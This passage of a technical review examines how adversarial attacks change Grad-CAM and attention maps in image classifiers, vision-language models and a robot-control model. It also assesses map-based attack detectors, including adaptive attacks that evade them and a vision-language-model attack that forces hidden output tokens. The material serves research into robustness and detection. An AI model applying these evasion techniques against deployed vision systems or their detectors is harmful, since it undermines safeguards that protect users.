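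PGD made the model predict a wrong class, and the map for that class moved towards the place where the true class's map had been on the clean picture, so the map for the predicted class stayed in the same region after the attack. PGD also badly distorted the true class's map. A researcher who maps the predicted class could therefore conclude that the model still relies on the region containing the object, while one who maps the true class could conclude from the same picture that it no longer does.

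The pixel attack, by contrast, hardly changed the true class's map. It mostly distorted the map for the wrong class, which moved either towards the altered pixels or away from them.

The researchers also noticed that when one class's map retreated from an altered pixel, another class's map could concentrate on it. They took this as a sign that the network had learned complementary features. Their formula suggests a simpler reason. Unlike standard Grad-CAM, it uses the gradient of the class's probability instead of its logit, and it has no ReLU. Probabilities sum to one, so a change in any activation $A$ must leave their total unchanged:

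$$\sum_c p_c = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_c \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A} = 0$$

Each map is a weighted sum of these gradients, so the maps for all ten classes add up to zero at every cell. If one class's value rises at a cell, the other nine values there must fall by the same total amount. If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, at least part of the pattern results from this arithmetic and would appear in any network.

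The attack's effect also depended on the kind of map. The paper includes a second set of maps, made from the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. On these, PGD spread the bright area around the object for both the true and the wrong class, whereas the same attack on the same network left the first set in place.

### Changed maps with right answers, and similar maps with wrong ones

If changes in the map explained why models fail, maps and answers would change together. Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) tested this on face recognition in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*. They trained five convolutional networks to recognise 50 people from VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs, then computed FGSM perturbations on ResNet-50 and used them to attack all five.

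To compare maps, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores two pictures window by window and averages the results. For windows $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$,

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. Identical pictures score 1. Chakraborty and colleagues converted the score to a dissimilarity, $(1-\text{SSIM})/2$, and averaged it over the test pictures. The table sets their results beside the networks' accuracy on pictures without preprocessing.

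| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, ε = 0.01 | Map dissimilarity, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Map dissimilarity, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 91.9% | 91.6% | 0.099 | 89.9% | 0.127 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.5% | 91.9% | 0.128 | 70.6% | 0.292 |
| ResNet-101 | 90.9% | 92.2% | 0.085 | 61.8% | 0.262 |
| Inception v3 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 0.161 | 25.3% | 0.296 |
| Xception | 92.6% | 92.6% | 0.162 | 56.4% | 0.280 |

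At the smallest budget, the average dissimilarity was already half its value at the largest, but accuracy had dropped by at most half a percentage point on every network. At the largest budget, the maps of ResNet-50 and Inception v3 had changed by almost the same amount, but ResNet-50 was still right on 71% of the pictures and Inception v3 on 25%. These figures do not fit the paper's conclusion that "This dissimilarity is why models fail when attacked".

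Chakraborty and colleagues also call VGG-16 the most stable network. Its maps changed least, but the perturbations were generated using ResNet-50 and hardly affected VGG-16's answers. When the team attacked VGG-16 directly, the example maps shifted clearly.

SSIM does not distinguish movement from spreading. The researchers saw both. Sometimes the background lit up, and sometimes the bright region grew or shrank, and they could not predict which would happen to a given picture. SSIM also reacts strongly to faint changes in dark areas. With the usual constants, a uniform window that brightens from 0 to 0.1 scores about 0.01, while one that brightens from 0.5 to 0.6 scores about 0.98. A dim glow over the dark part of a map could therefore account for much of the dissimilarity.

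Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) report the opposite case, a wrong answer with a similar map, in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. They attacked ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a vision transformer, on CIFAR and ImageNet images. One of their four attacks was DeepFool, which approximates the boundary between two classes as flat and looks for the smallest change to the image that crosses it. DeepFool changed the model's answer on every image in every setting, and FGSM changed it on between 59% and 95% of images.

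Lorenz and colleagues compared clean and attacked Grad-CAM maps by SSIM and mean squared difference, and plotted the results without giving summary numbers. DeepFool, the most successful attack, changed the maps least on every dataset and model, though many images still had clearly different maps.

Mean squared difference and SSIM complement each other, because a faint background barely changes the mean squared difference but clearly changes SSIM. In the earlier example of a 49-cell map with four bright cells, raising the other 45 cells to 0.1 gives a mean squared difference of 0.009, while moving all four bright cells gives 0.163, although only the raised background affects the entropy. Two maps that score well on both measures therefore probably match in spread as well as position.

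A plausible explanation is that DeepFool stops as soon as the answer changes, while PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps. A smaller change to the picture usually changes the activations less, even though DeepFool, unlike some attacks, doesn't try to preserve the map. DeepFool also tends to reach a class close to the original. If it changes the answer from one breed of dog to another, the same part of the picture is likely to support both.

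### Spreading and narrowing in vision-language models

Much recent work studies attacks on vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures. *Hidden Tail* contains the clearest example of a map that spreads. Its attack makes a model give a normal answer and then continue with special tokens that users cannot see, which wastes computing time. On Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the attack increased the average output from 80 tokens to 1,543.

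The researchers drew Grad-CAM maps for two pictures, one of a cat and one of a dog tied to a fire hydrant. Before the attack, the maps had sparse highlights, perhaps because the model relied more on the question than on the picture. After the attack, they were bright almost everywhere. The paper gives no measure of the change, and two pictures are too few to show how common it is.

The spread is also hard to interpret. A model that generates text produces a new set of logits for every token, and the paper's discussion does not specify which token the maps explain. If the clean maps explain words and the attacked maps explain hidden tokens, the comparison mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of explaining a different output.

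Qwen2.5-VL still answered questions about the attacked pictures well, even though its maps were diffuse. A second language model scored the answers for correctness, clarity and quality, and gave an average of 4.75 out of 5 for attacked pictures and 4.72 for clean ones.

The published maps come from an attack with a perturbation budget of 64/255. With a budget of 8/255, the same attack never pushed the output to its maximum length. Most studies of classifiers use much weaker perturbations than 64/255. Lorenz and colleagues, for example, allowed 4/255 for PGD on ImageNet.

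An attack can also narrow a model's focus. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) targets the vision encoder, the part of a vision-language model that turns the picture into tokens. Many models share the same encoder, often the one from CLIP. The encoder adds a class token, which collects information from the tokens for all the patches of the picture. The paper plots the self-attention weights from the class token to each patch, averaged over the heads of a layer. These weights are not a Grad-CAM map, but they are informative, since the model performed better when the researchers kept only the tokens with the highest weights than when they kept tokens chosen at random.

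The simplest attack on an encoder pushes the picture's features as far as possible from their clean values. In the plot, 50 steps of this attack left a few tokens dominating the attention. Mei and colleagues considered this a weakness, because the attack may damage only a few aspects of the model's representation of the picture. Their own version also steers the features towards a prototype, which is the average of the features of a group of dissimilar pictures. They report that during the attack, attention shifts towards the background or distracting objects.

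The simple and guided attacks did similar damage. After 100 steps on the LLaVA-1.5 model, the simple attack reduced the caption score on the COCO photographs by 93.8%, and the guided one by 95.5%. On questions about pictures, the reductions were 48.4% and 52.2%. A concentrated attention pattern therefore did not mean that an attack had failed, and spreading the attack over more features made it only slightly more effective.

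Mei and colleagues divided each curve by its own maximum, so the plot shows only relative heights, not how much the attention narrowed. Encoder attacks also do not always narrow the attention. In Hu and colleagues' attack on CLIP, the heatmaps became more diffuse or displaced.

### Patches that attract attention and patches that do not

An adversarial patch changes one small area of the picture, often without a limit on how much each pixel may change. An attacker can print it and put it in front of a camera. Because researchers know where the patch is, they can check whether a map moves towards it.

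In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) used a patch to attack OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from a camera picture and a written instruction. The patch covered 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the 224 × 224 picture. They optimised it to move the encoder's output away from its values for the clean picture and to disturb the match between the picture and the instruction.

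They then put the patch in the top left corner and plotted the attention weights from words in the instruction to places in the picture. On clean pictures, the words attended to the robot arm and the relevant objects. With the adversarial patch, attention concentrated on the patch in both the first and last layers. A patch of random noise in the same corner left the first-layer pattern largely unchanged, so the adversarial content attracted the attention, not simply the presence of something unusual.

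The patches tended to look like a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoder had overfitted to robot arms, which appear in almost all of its training pictures. That would help explain why words that attend to the real arm in clean pictures attend to the patch when it is present.

A robot can also fail without such a shift in attention. Across four sets of simulated tasks, OpenVLA failed on about 25% of attempts with clean pictures, 47% with a random patch and 100% with the adversarial patch, yet its attention looked stable in the examples with the random patch. The random patch may sometimes have hidden an object the robot needed, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge their own patches could.

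Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, got a different result with patches that people can hardly see. They attacked four image classifiers so that each labelled ImageNet pictures as "toaster". They then tested an older claim that a patch works by attracting the classifier's attention, by checking whether the brightest point of each attacked picture's Grad-CAM map fell inside the patch. Several defences rely on this claim to find patches.

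On average, it fell outside in 70% of cases, with 54% for ResNet-50 and 81% for Swin Base, a vision transformer. Dutta and Zhang conclude that the patches do not draw attention to themselves, and that this helps them get past defences.

The patch covered 14% of the picture, so a randomly placed peak would land in it 14% of the time. The actual peaks landed in it 30% of the time on average, about twice as often as chance, and 46% of the time for ResNet-50. The patch need not have drawn the peaks there, however. The attack chooses the patch's location partly by looking for a bright area in the clean picture's Grad-CAM map, so some of the peaks were probably there already. Separating the two explanations would require counting how often the clean map's peak lay in the same area.

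A defence that searched around the brightest point would still miss most of these patches. But the measure depends on only one point in each map, so the rest of the map could have spread or narrowed without affecting it.

### Attack, architecture or kind of map?

| Study | Model and attack | Kind of map | Reported change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Inception v3, StepLL | Grad-CAM and LIME | Movement, scattering | Overlap for movement, pictures for scattering |
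| *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* | ResNet, PGD | Grad-CAM | Predicted class in place, true class distorted | Pictures |
| The same paper | ResNet, PGD | Pixel gradients | Spreading | Pictures |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Five convolutional networks, FGSM | Grad-CAM | Expansion, shrinking and movement | SSIM for overall change, pictures for its direction |
| Lorenz and colleagues | ResNets and Swin-T, DeepFool | Grad-CAM | Little change on many images | SSIM and squared difference |
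| *Hidden Tail* | Qwen2.5-VL, PGD | Grad-CAM | Spreading | Two pictures |
| Mei and colleagues | CLIP encoder, unguided attack | Self-attention | Narrowing | Plot |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA, visible patch | Self-attention | Movement to the patch, narrowing | Pictures |
| Dutta and Zhang | Four classifiers, invisible patch | Grad-CAM | Peak usually outside the patch | Position of the peak |

The type of attack is the best-supported explanation for these differences, because several studies varied the attack while keeping the model and the kind of map the same. Lorenz and colleagues found smaller changes with DeepFool than with their other attacks. Mei and colleagues found different attention patterns with and without guidance, and the pixel attack on CIFAR-10 altered different maps than PGD did. Perturbation size also matters, as the repeated StepLL rounds and the larger FGSM budgets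 show.

The result can depend on the kind of map and the class it explains, even for a single attack, as the PGD examples on CIFAR-10 show. These examples are only visual and come from one network, but the effect of the class follows directly from how Grad-CAM works. This effect also makes it hard to combine studies that do not name the class.

Evidence about the effect of architecture is weaker. Chakraborty and colleagues compared five networks but computed the attack on only one of them. Dutta and Zhang tested four classifiers, but they optimised patches separately for each one and chose locations that depended on that model's own maps. The DeepFool result held for both convolutional networks and a transformer, which suggests that architecture is not decisive, at least for that attack. The two patch studies differ in the model, the kind of map, the visibility of the patch and how the researchers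 chose its position, so the contrast between their results has no single explanation.

Comparing attacks with random perturbations of the same size would help separate the effect of an attack from a map's ordinary sensitivity to noise. Xu and colleagues included this control for self-attention. Wu, Chakraborty, Lorenz and their colleagues, who measured Grad-CAM maps over whole test sets, did not report one.

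None of these comparisons measures map entropy both before and after the attack. The claims that maps spread out are based on pictures, and the measurements are of position or overall similarity. Related work does measure entropy, including a detector that uses another kind of heatmap and a study of self-attention under blur and noise, but those results don't show how the entropy of Grad-CAM maps changes under attack.

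New kinds of attack also keep appearing. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) covered roughly 2% of a picture with thin rectangles and changed ResNet-50's answer on 98.4% of 500 ImageNet pictures, using only the model's output scores. They mainly measured the success rate, the number of queries and the running time. Like the pixel attack on CIFAR-10, the rectangles change a few pixels strongly, so PGD results are a poor guide to their effect on a Grad-CAM map.

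## Can the spread of a map reveal an attacked image?

A detector gives each image a score that tends to be higher for attacked images than for clean ones, and flags the image if its score is above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacked images it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

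### The interquartile range of pixel scores

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, built such a detector on leave-one-out attribution, which needs no gradients. The method sets one input value to zero, runs the model again, and records how far the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls. With $f(x)_c$ for that probability and $x_{(i)}$ for the picture without value $i$,

$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c$$

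Repeating this for every value gives a map. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the map takes 3,072 extra runs of the model.

The scores varied more on attacked images than on clean ones. The team tried three measures of this variation and chose the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores:

$$\text{IQR}(\phi(x)) = Q_{0.75} - Q_{0.25}$$

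The IQR, which Yang and colleagues call "dispersion", measures how much the scores vary, not how widely they are spread over the picture. A map with the same score everywhere has the highest possible entropy and an IQR of 0. The earlier map with four bright cells out of 49 also has an IQR of 0, because more than three quarters of its cells are equal. Doubling every score doubles the IQR but leaves the entropy unchanged. A high IQR on attacked images is therefore not evidence that their maps have high entropy.

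The IQR probably reflects how easily the model's answer changes. If no single pixel affects the probability much, all the scores are close to zero, and so is the IQR. Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks tend to move images into an unstable region of the model's decision surface.

### Confident wrong answers

Some attacked images are far from any boundary between classes. The C&W attack, which Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used to test detectors, looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

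$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z$ denotes the logits, $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack gains nothing from raising the logit of class $t$ further once it is the largest. With a larger $\kappa$, the attack continues until that logit exceeds all others by at least $\kappa$, so the model gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

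Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the IQR works poorly on such images, and softmax may explain why. A class's probability $p$ changes with its own logit at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at $p = 0.6$ but only about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. Removing a pixel that shifts the logit by the same small amount therefore changes the probability about 240 times less at $p = 0.999$. All the leave-one-out scores shrink, and the attacked image looks like any other image that the model classifies confidently.

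The team's solution was to look at middle layers too. An attacked image starts out almost identical to the clean one and ends up with a very different output, so its activations must drift away gradually from layer to layer. The researchers expected neurons in the middle of the network to retain some sign of uncertainty. For a neuron $n$ with activation $f_n$, the scores are

$$\phi_{f_n}(x)_i = f_n(x) - f_n(x_{(i)})$$

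This takes no extra runs, because the masked pictures have already passed through those layers. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, then combines the neurons' IQRs into one score. It learned from 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean images for each attack.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the AUC was between 0.981 and 0.999 for all six attacks. A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacked images when false alarms have to be rare. With a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the AUC against C&W was 0.958, but the detector found only 7% of attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

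The middle layers helped with confident errors. After training on C&W images with $\kappa$ between 1 and 29, the detector had an AUC of 0.840 on similar images, while the best of three rival methods reached 0.649. Its AUC was 0.988 on images with $\kappa = 50$ but only 0.711 on images with $\kappa = 0$. In the main comparison, where the training and test images came from the same version of the attack, its AUC against C&W was 0.995. The detector also did not always transfer to other attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it found 82% of FGSM images after training on FGSM but 4% after training on C&W.

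A later detector also struggles with attacks that keep going after the answer has changed. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a small dark square over the picture and classify it again at each of $n$ positions. They then average the entropy of the class probabilities:

$$H_{\text{SMCE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(-\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\Big)$$

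Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ when the square is at position $i$. This entropy is taken over classes, not over the cells of a map, and measures how uncertain the model's prediction is when part of the picture is missing.

Li and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a square of 7 × 7 pixels. They report precision and recall, which imply the following false-alarm rates:

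| Attack | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA (changes few pixels) | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% |
| BIM (iterated FGSM) | 81% | 56% |

These figures are optimistic because the team picked the best threshold for each attack, whereas someone using the detector in practice would not know which attack to expect. The method also needs an accurate classifier. With a ResNet-18 that was 81% accurate instead of 96%, detection accuracy fell by 10 to 21 percentage points, because that model's predictions were uncertain for many clean images too.

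DeepFool was among the easiest attacks for this detector to detect, although it changed Grad-CAM maps least in the comparison by Lorenz and colleagues. Detectors that measure the model's uncertainty and detectors that measure changes in the map may therefore miss different attacks.

### Local entropy on VGG19

The detector in *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps*, by Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann, comes closer to map entropy. Its maps come from guided backpropagation, which sends activations from the last convolutional layer back to the pixels and tends to redraw the outlines of the input. The team converted each map to grey and computed an entropy for every patch of 3 × 3 pixels:

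$$S_k = -\sum_{i,j} h_k(i,j)\log_2 h_k(i,j)$$

The score is the average of $S_k$ over all patches. The researchers define $h_k$ as a normalised histogram of the patch. If the histogram counts grey levels, like the MATLAB function that Samek and colleagues used, a flat patch has an entropy of 0 and a patch with nine different greys has $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. In that case, the average measures fine texture more than the size of the highlight. Faint noise on a black background can raise the average a lot if it changes the grey levels.

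The team tested five attacks on VGG19 using ImageNet images. The gradient attack lowers the true class's probability in a single step. The boundary attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the clean one. If the test included failed attacks, the last column gives the smallest share of them that the detector could have flagged.

| Attack | Changed the answer | Flagged at 1% false alarms | Failed attacks flagged, at least |
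|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.5% | 95.4% | 39% |
| Gradient attack | 49.9% | 92.2% | 84% |
| One-pixel attack | 62.0% | 91.7% | 78% |
| DeepFool | 60.6% | 93.6% | 84% |
| Boundary attack | 94.0% | 93.4% | 0% |

The gradient attack succeeded on only 49.9% of the images. Even if the detector flagged all of those, it would also have to flag 84% of the failed attacks to reach the 92.2% in this column. A score that flags so many failed attacks would be detecting the added perturbation, not a disrupted decision.

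Amirian and colleagues do not say whether the test included failed attacks. They limit their confidence figures to successful attacks but not their detection rates, which suggests that failed attacks were included. If they scored only successful attacks, the table is irrelevant to the question. The success rates are also puzzling, since DeepFool changed the answer on every image in the experiments by Lorenz and colleagues.

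The researchers conclude that the detector is more sensitive to attacks that fool the network more strongly, because it did best on FGSM and the boundary attack. But it detected DeepFool at a higher rate than the boundary attack when the false-alarm rate was 1%, 5% or 10%. The detection rates also vary by less than four percentage points, while the attacks' success rates vary by 44. Reporting results separately for successful and failed attacks would have shown whether the conclusion holds.

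### Flagging attacks that fail

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) did report the two groups separately, for adversarial patches. Its detector uses activations from the first convolutional layer instead of a Grad-CAM map. It adds up the feature maps, marks every cell above a threshold, and groups neighbouring marked cells into clusters. It does this at 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95% of the maximum. A small neural network then classifies the image from how four quantities change with the threshold: the number of marked cells, the number of clusters, the average distance between cells in a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters.

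In tests of single-patch attacks on ImageNet pictures, SpaNN's accuracy was 96.7% on a mix of clean pictures and successful attacks, and 96.4% when the attacks had failed. An older detector, Themis, was slightly better on successful attacks, at 97.7%, but dropped to 59.2% on failed ones. Themis covers suspicious areas and raises an alarm if the model's answer changes. When an attack has failed, the answer is usually still right, and covering the patch often doesn't change it.

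Byrd Victorica and colleagues count this as an advantage of SpaNN, because it can raise an alarm before an attack succeeds. But an alarm is no evidence that the model's decision changed, because SpaNN detects the trace that a patch leaves in an early layer, whether or not the later layers go wrong. Any score computed from a heatmap could likewise separate attacked from clean images very well and still reveal nothing about how the attack works.

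### Attacks and random noise

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023), Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues attacked VGG-16 with DLFuzz, a method that looks for wrong answers while activating as many neurons as possible. As a control, they generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as each perturbation. This noise rarely changes the answer. They made heatmaps for every convolutional layer and compared them with those of the clean images. They call these maps Grad-CAM, although their formula uses the signs of the gradients with respect to a layer's weights.

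Both kinds of noise changed the maps, and on average the attacks changed them more. The amount of noise alone cannot explain the difference. It could come from the pattern of the perturbation or from the change in the model's answer, but the comparison does not show which.

Renkhoff and colleagues called a layer "compromised" if its map changed by more than the median change under Gaussian noise. By that definition, half of the noisy pictures also compromise a layer. The attacks compromised a layer about 40% to 80% of the time, depending on their strength. Some attacks changed the model's answer without compromising any layer.

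Several of the same researchers then designed a map meant to ignore random noise. In *NoiseCAM*, Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023) weighted the feature maps of an early layer in two ways, with one weight per feature map and with a separate weight for each cell, and subtracted the second set of weights from the first. They expected the resulting map to highlight the perturbation, and their detector raised an alarm if the map contained more than three clusters. In their example, the map was blank for the clean picture and the one with Gaussian noise. They report that this detector was more accurate than comparing heatmaps with a noise threshold.

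A test on traffic signs had much worse results. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2026) applied NoiseCAM to a small convolutional network that classified 90% of clean signs correctly. It replaced the cluster count with a "top-K concentration ratio", presumably the share of the map's total in its brightest cells, and flagged pictures whose ratio was above the median for noisy pictures.

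The abstract gives a detection rate of about 53%. In the detailed results, however, this figure matches the accuracy on an equal mix of attacked and unattacked images, where guessing would give 50%. The AUC against FGSM was 0.52 to 0.53. As the perturbation budget grew from 0.01 to 0.10, the attacks fooled the network more often, but the detection rate fell from 45% to 32%.

In another test, the rule flagged pictures with more concentrated maps, and its AUC was 0.392. An AUC below 0.5 means the attacked pictures tended to score lower, so their maps were probably less concentrated. Reversing the rule would have given an AUC of 0.608, which is still poor. In the example pictures, the attacked maps stayed on the sign, but their peak was lower and their brightness slightly more diffuse.

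The model's confidence was a better signal than the map. A detector that used confidence alone had an AUC of 0.78 to 0.83 and found over 90% of the attacks, but also raised many false alarms. The signs were only 32 × 32 pixels and the network was much shallower than VGG-16, so these results do not refute the original results on larger pictures. They do show that an attack can succeed without leaving a recognisable mark on the map.

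### Attention maps in vision transformers

Detectors for vision transformers can use the model's own attention weights. In *Protego*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) visualised these weights with attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers into a single map. They also used a version of rollout that, like Grad-CAM, uses gradients for a class, but starts from attention weights instead of feature maps. The highlighted regions differed between attacked and normal images. The team trained a detector for vision transformers and reports an AUC above 0.95 for each of six attacks.

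*ViTGuard* (2024) works without a clean copy of the picture. It hides parts of the input, and a second model, a masked autoencoder, fills them in. The transformer processes both the original and the reconstruction. The detector compares their attention maps and class tokens, and a large distance suggests an attack. Because it compares two maps of one picture, it can respond to a highlight that moves as well as to one that spreads. A high score could still come from a poor reconstruction, so the score does not identify what the attack did.

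### When attacks are rare

Detection rates come from tests in which attacked images are common, often half of the total. Suppose instead that one image in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector finds 92% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%, as Amirian and colleagues report for the gradient attack. Among a million images, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 92 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean images, which is 9,999 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is

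$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.92 \times 0.0001}{0.92 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.009$$

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. If one image in ten were an attack, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

If one image in 10,000 is attacked, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half of the alarms to be real. Yang and colleagues tested each attack with 1,000 clean images, which is too few to measure a rate that low. Even if a test of that size produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be 0.3%.

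### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows the score can include it in the attack. If $s(x')$ is the score and $\tau$ the threshold, the attacker can minimise

$$\text{attack loss}(x') + \mu \max\big(0,\; s(x') - \tau\big)$$

where $\mu$ sets how much evading the detector matters. The score only has to fall below the threshold, so the map does not have to match the clean one, although some attacks can achieve that too. An attack of this kind, designed with knowledge of the detector, is an adaptive attack.

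Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and managed to evade all of them with adaptive attacks. One detector was a neural network that had learned to separate attacked images from clean ones. On MNIST, it was right 98% of the time when the attacker did not know about it. To evade it, they combined the classifier's logits $Z_F$ and the detector's score $Z_D$ into a single function with an extra class for "adversarial":

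$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

The extra class has the highest score when $Z_D$ is positive, that is, when the detector classifies the image as adversarial. An ordinary attack that gives a wrong class among the first $N$ the highest score therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. This attack succeeded every time, and the average size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10 the increase was below 5%.

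Most of the scores in this section have not been tested against an attacker who adjusts to them. Yang and colleagues, Amirian and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and the traffic-sign study report results only for attackers who ignore the detector, so their detection rates apply only to existing attacks. *ViTGuard* includes an adaptive attack and reports that the detector withstood it.

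Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, using patches meant to make a model overlook people. They trained the patches on a weighted sum of the usual attack loss and SpaNN's score, with five patches for each of seven weights. Giving more weight to evasion lowered SpaNN's detection rate, but reduced the patches' success rate faster. This is encouraging, but Carlini and Wagner warn that an obvious choice of loss often makes a detector look more robust than it is. SpaNN's thresholding and clustering steps are hard to optimise against because they have no useful gradients. An attacker who used a smooth approximation of them might do better.

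## Does a Grad-CAM map show what the model used?

If we take a wider map to mean that the model relied on a wider part of the picture, we assume that the map is faithful, meaning that it highlights only what the model used. Researchers can check this assumption on clean images. The result depends on the network's final layers and on whether "what the model used" means cells of the last feature maps or pixels of the picture.

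### What averaging the gradients loses

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of the logit's gradient over all cells. Draelos and Carin object that this average hides differences between places. A feature can raise the logit in one part of the picture, lower it in another and have no effect in a third, but Grad-CAM applies the same weight to all three.

Suppose a network has one 2 × 2 feature map and ends in a linear layer with a separate weight for each cell. The gradient of the logit with respect to each cell is that cell's weight, and each cell contributes its activation times its weight to the logit.

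| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Contribution to the logit | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Top right | 4 | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is (3 − 1 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1, so the Grad-CAM map is the same as the feature map. Its two brightest cells are the top right, which lowered the logit by 4, and the bottom left, which had no effect. The only cell that raised the logit is half as bright.

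Draelos and Carin propose leaving out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds up the products over the feature maps:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

Users then set the negative values to zero, as with Grad-CAM. In the example, this leaves one bright cell in the top left. If a network ends in a single linear layer, the values before zeroing add up to the logit minus its bias term, so each value is that cell's exact contribution to the logit.

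In this example, averaging the gradients raises the entropy from 0 bits for HiResCAM to 1.52 bits for Grad-CAM, out of a possible 2. Averaging can also lower the entropy. If a feature's gradient is 1 in half of the cells and −1 in the other half, the average is zero, so the feature vanishes from the Grad-CAM map even if it is active only where it raises the logit. If the feature was widespread, losing it makes the map too compact.

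On real pictures, Grad-CAM maps are more often too wide. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps for photographs of 20 kinds of object. For 16 of the 20 kinds, workers chose the Grad-CAM highlight as the bigger one more often than the HiResCAM highlight, and for all 20 they more often chose it as the smoother or rounder one. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and 14% the HiResCAM one. For potted plants, the figures were 22% and 68%. Averaging therefore tends to raise entropy, but it may not have done so for a particular picture.

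Averaging keeps only the part of the gradient that is the same at every cell. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) proves that this part approximates the full gradient no better than the best single spatial pattern does, and equally well only if that pattern is also the same at every cell. On real images, even the best pattern accounted for only 30–35% of the gradient, measured by its squared values, so the average kept at most that much.

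Matching the object is a poor test of faithfulness, because a model may recognise a train by its tracks. Such comparisons also gave opposite results in the two papers. Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM maps overlapped slightly better with the outlines of objects, with an average IoU of 0.318 against 0.291 for HiResCAM on a ResNet-34. On brain scans, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured how much of a map's brightness fell inside the tumour, relative to a uniform map. HiResCAM scored 2.02 and Grad-CAM 1.65. The results probably disagree because the papers used different measures. Spreading over the whole object increases a map's overlap, while spreading past a small tumour reduces the share of brightness inside it.

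### Networks where averaging loses nothing

The objection does not apply to networks with the ending that class activation mapping requires: an average of each of the last feature maps over all positions, known as global average pooling, followed by one linear layer. In these networks, as noted earlier, the gradient is $w^c_k/Z$ at every cell of feature map $k$, so the average equals each of the values that went into it. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give the same map before ReLU:

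$$M^c_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij} = y^c - b^c$$

Apart from the factor $1/Z$, this is also the class activation map. The second equation means that the map accounts for the whole logit except the bias term $b^c$.

Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks of this kind. Inception v3, which Wu and colleagues attacked, ends the same way. VGG-16 instead passes every cell to three fully connected layers, and with that design neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to show what the model used. To show a difference between the two methods, Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling step from ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121.

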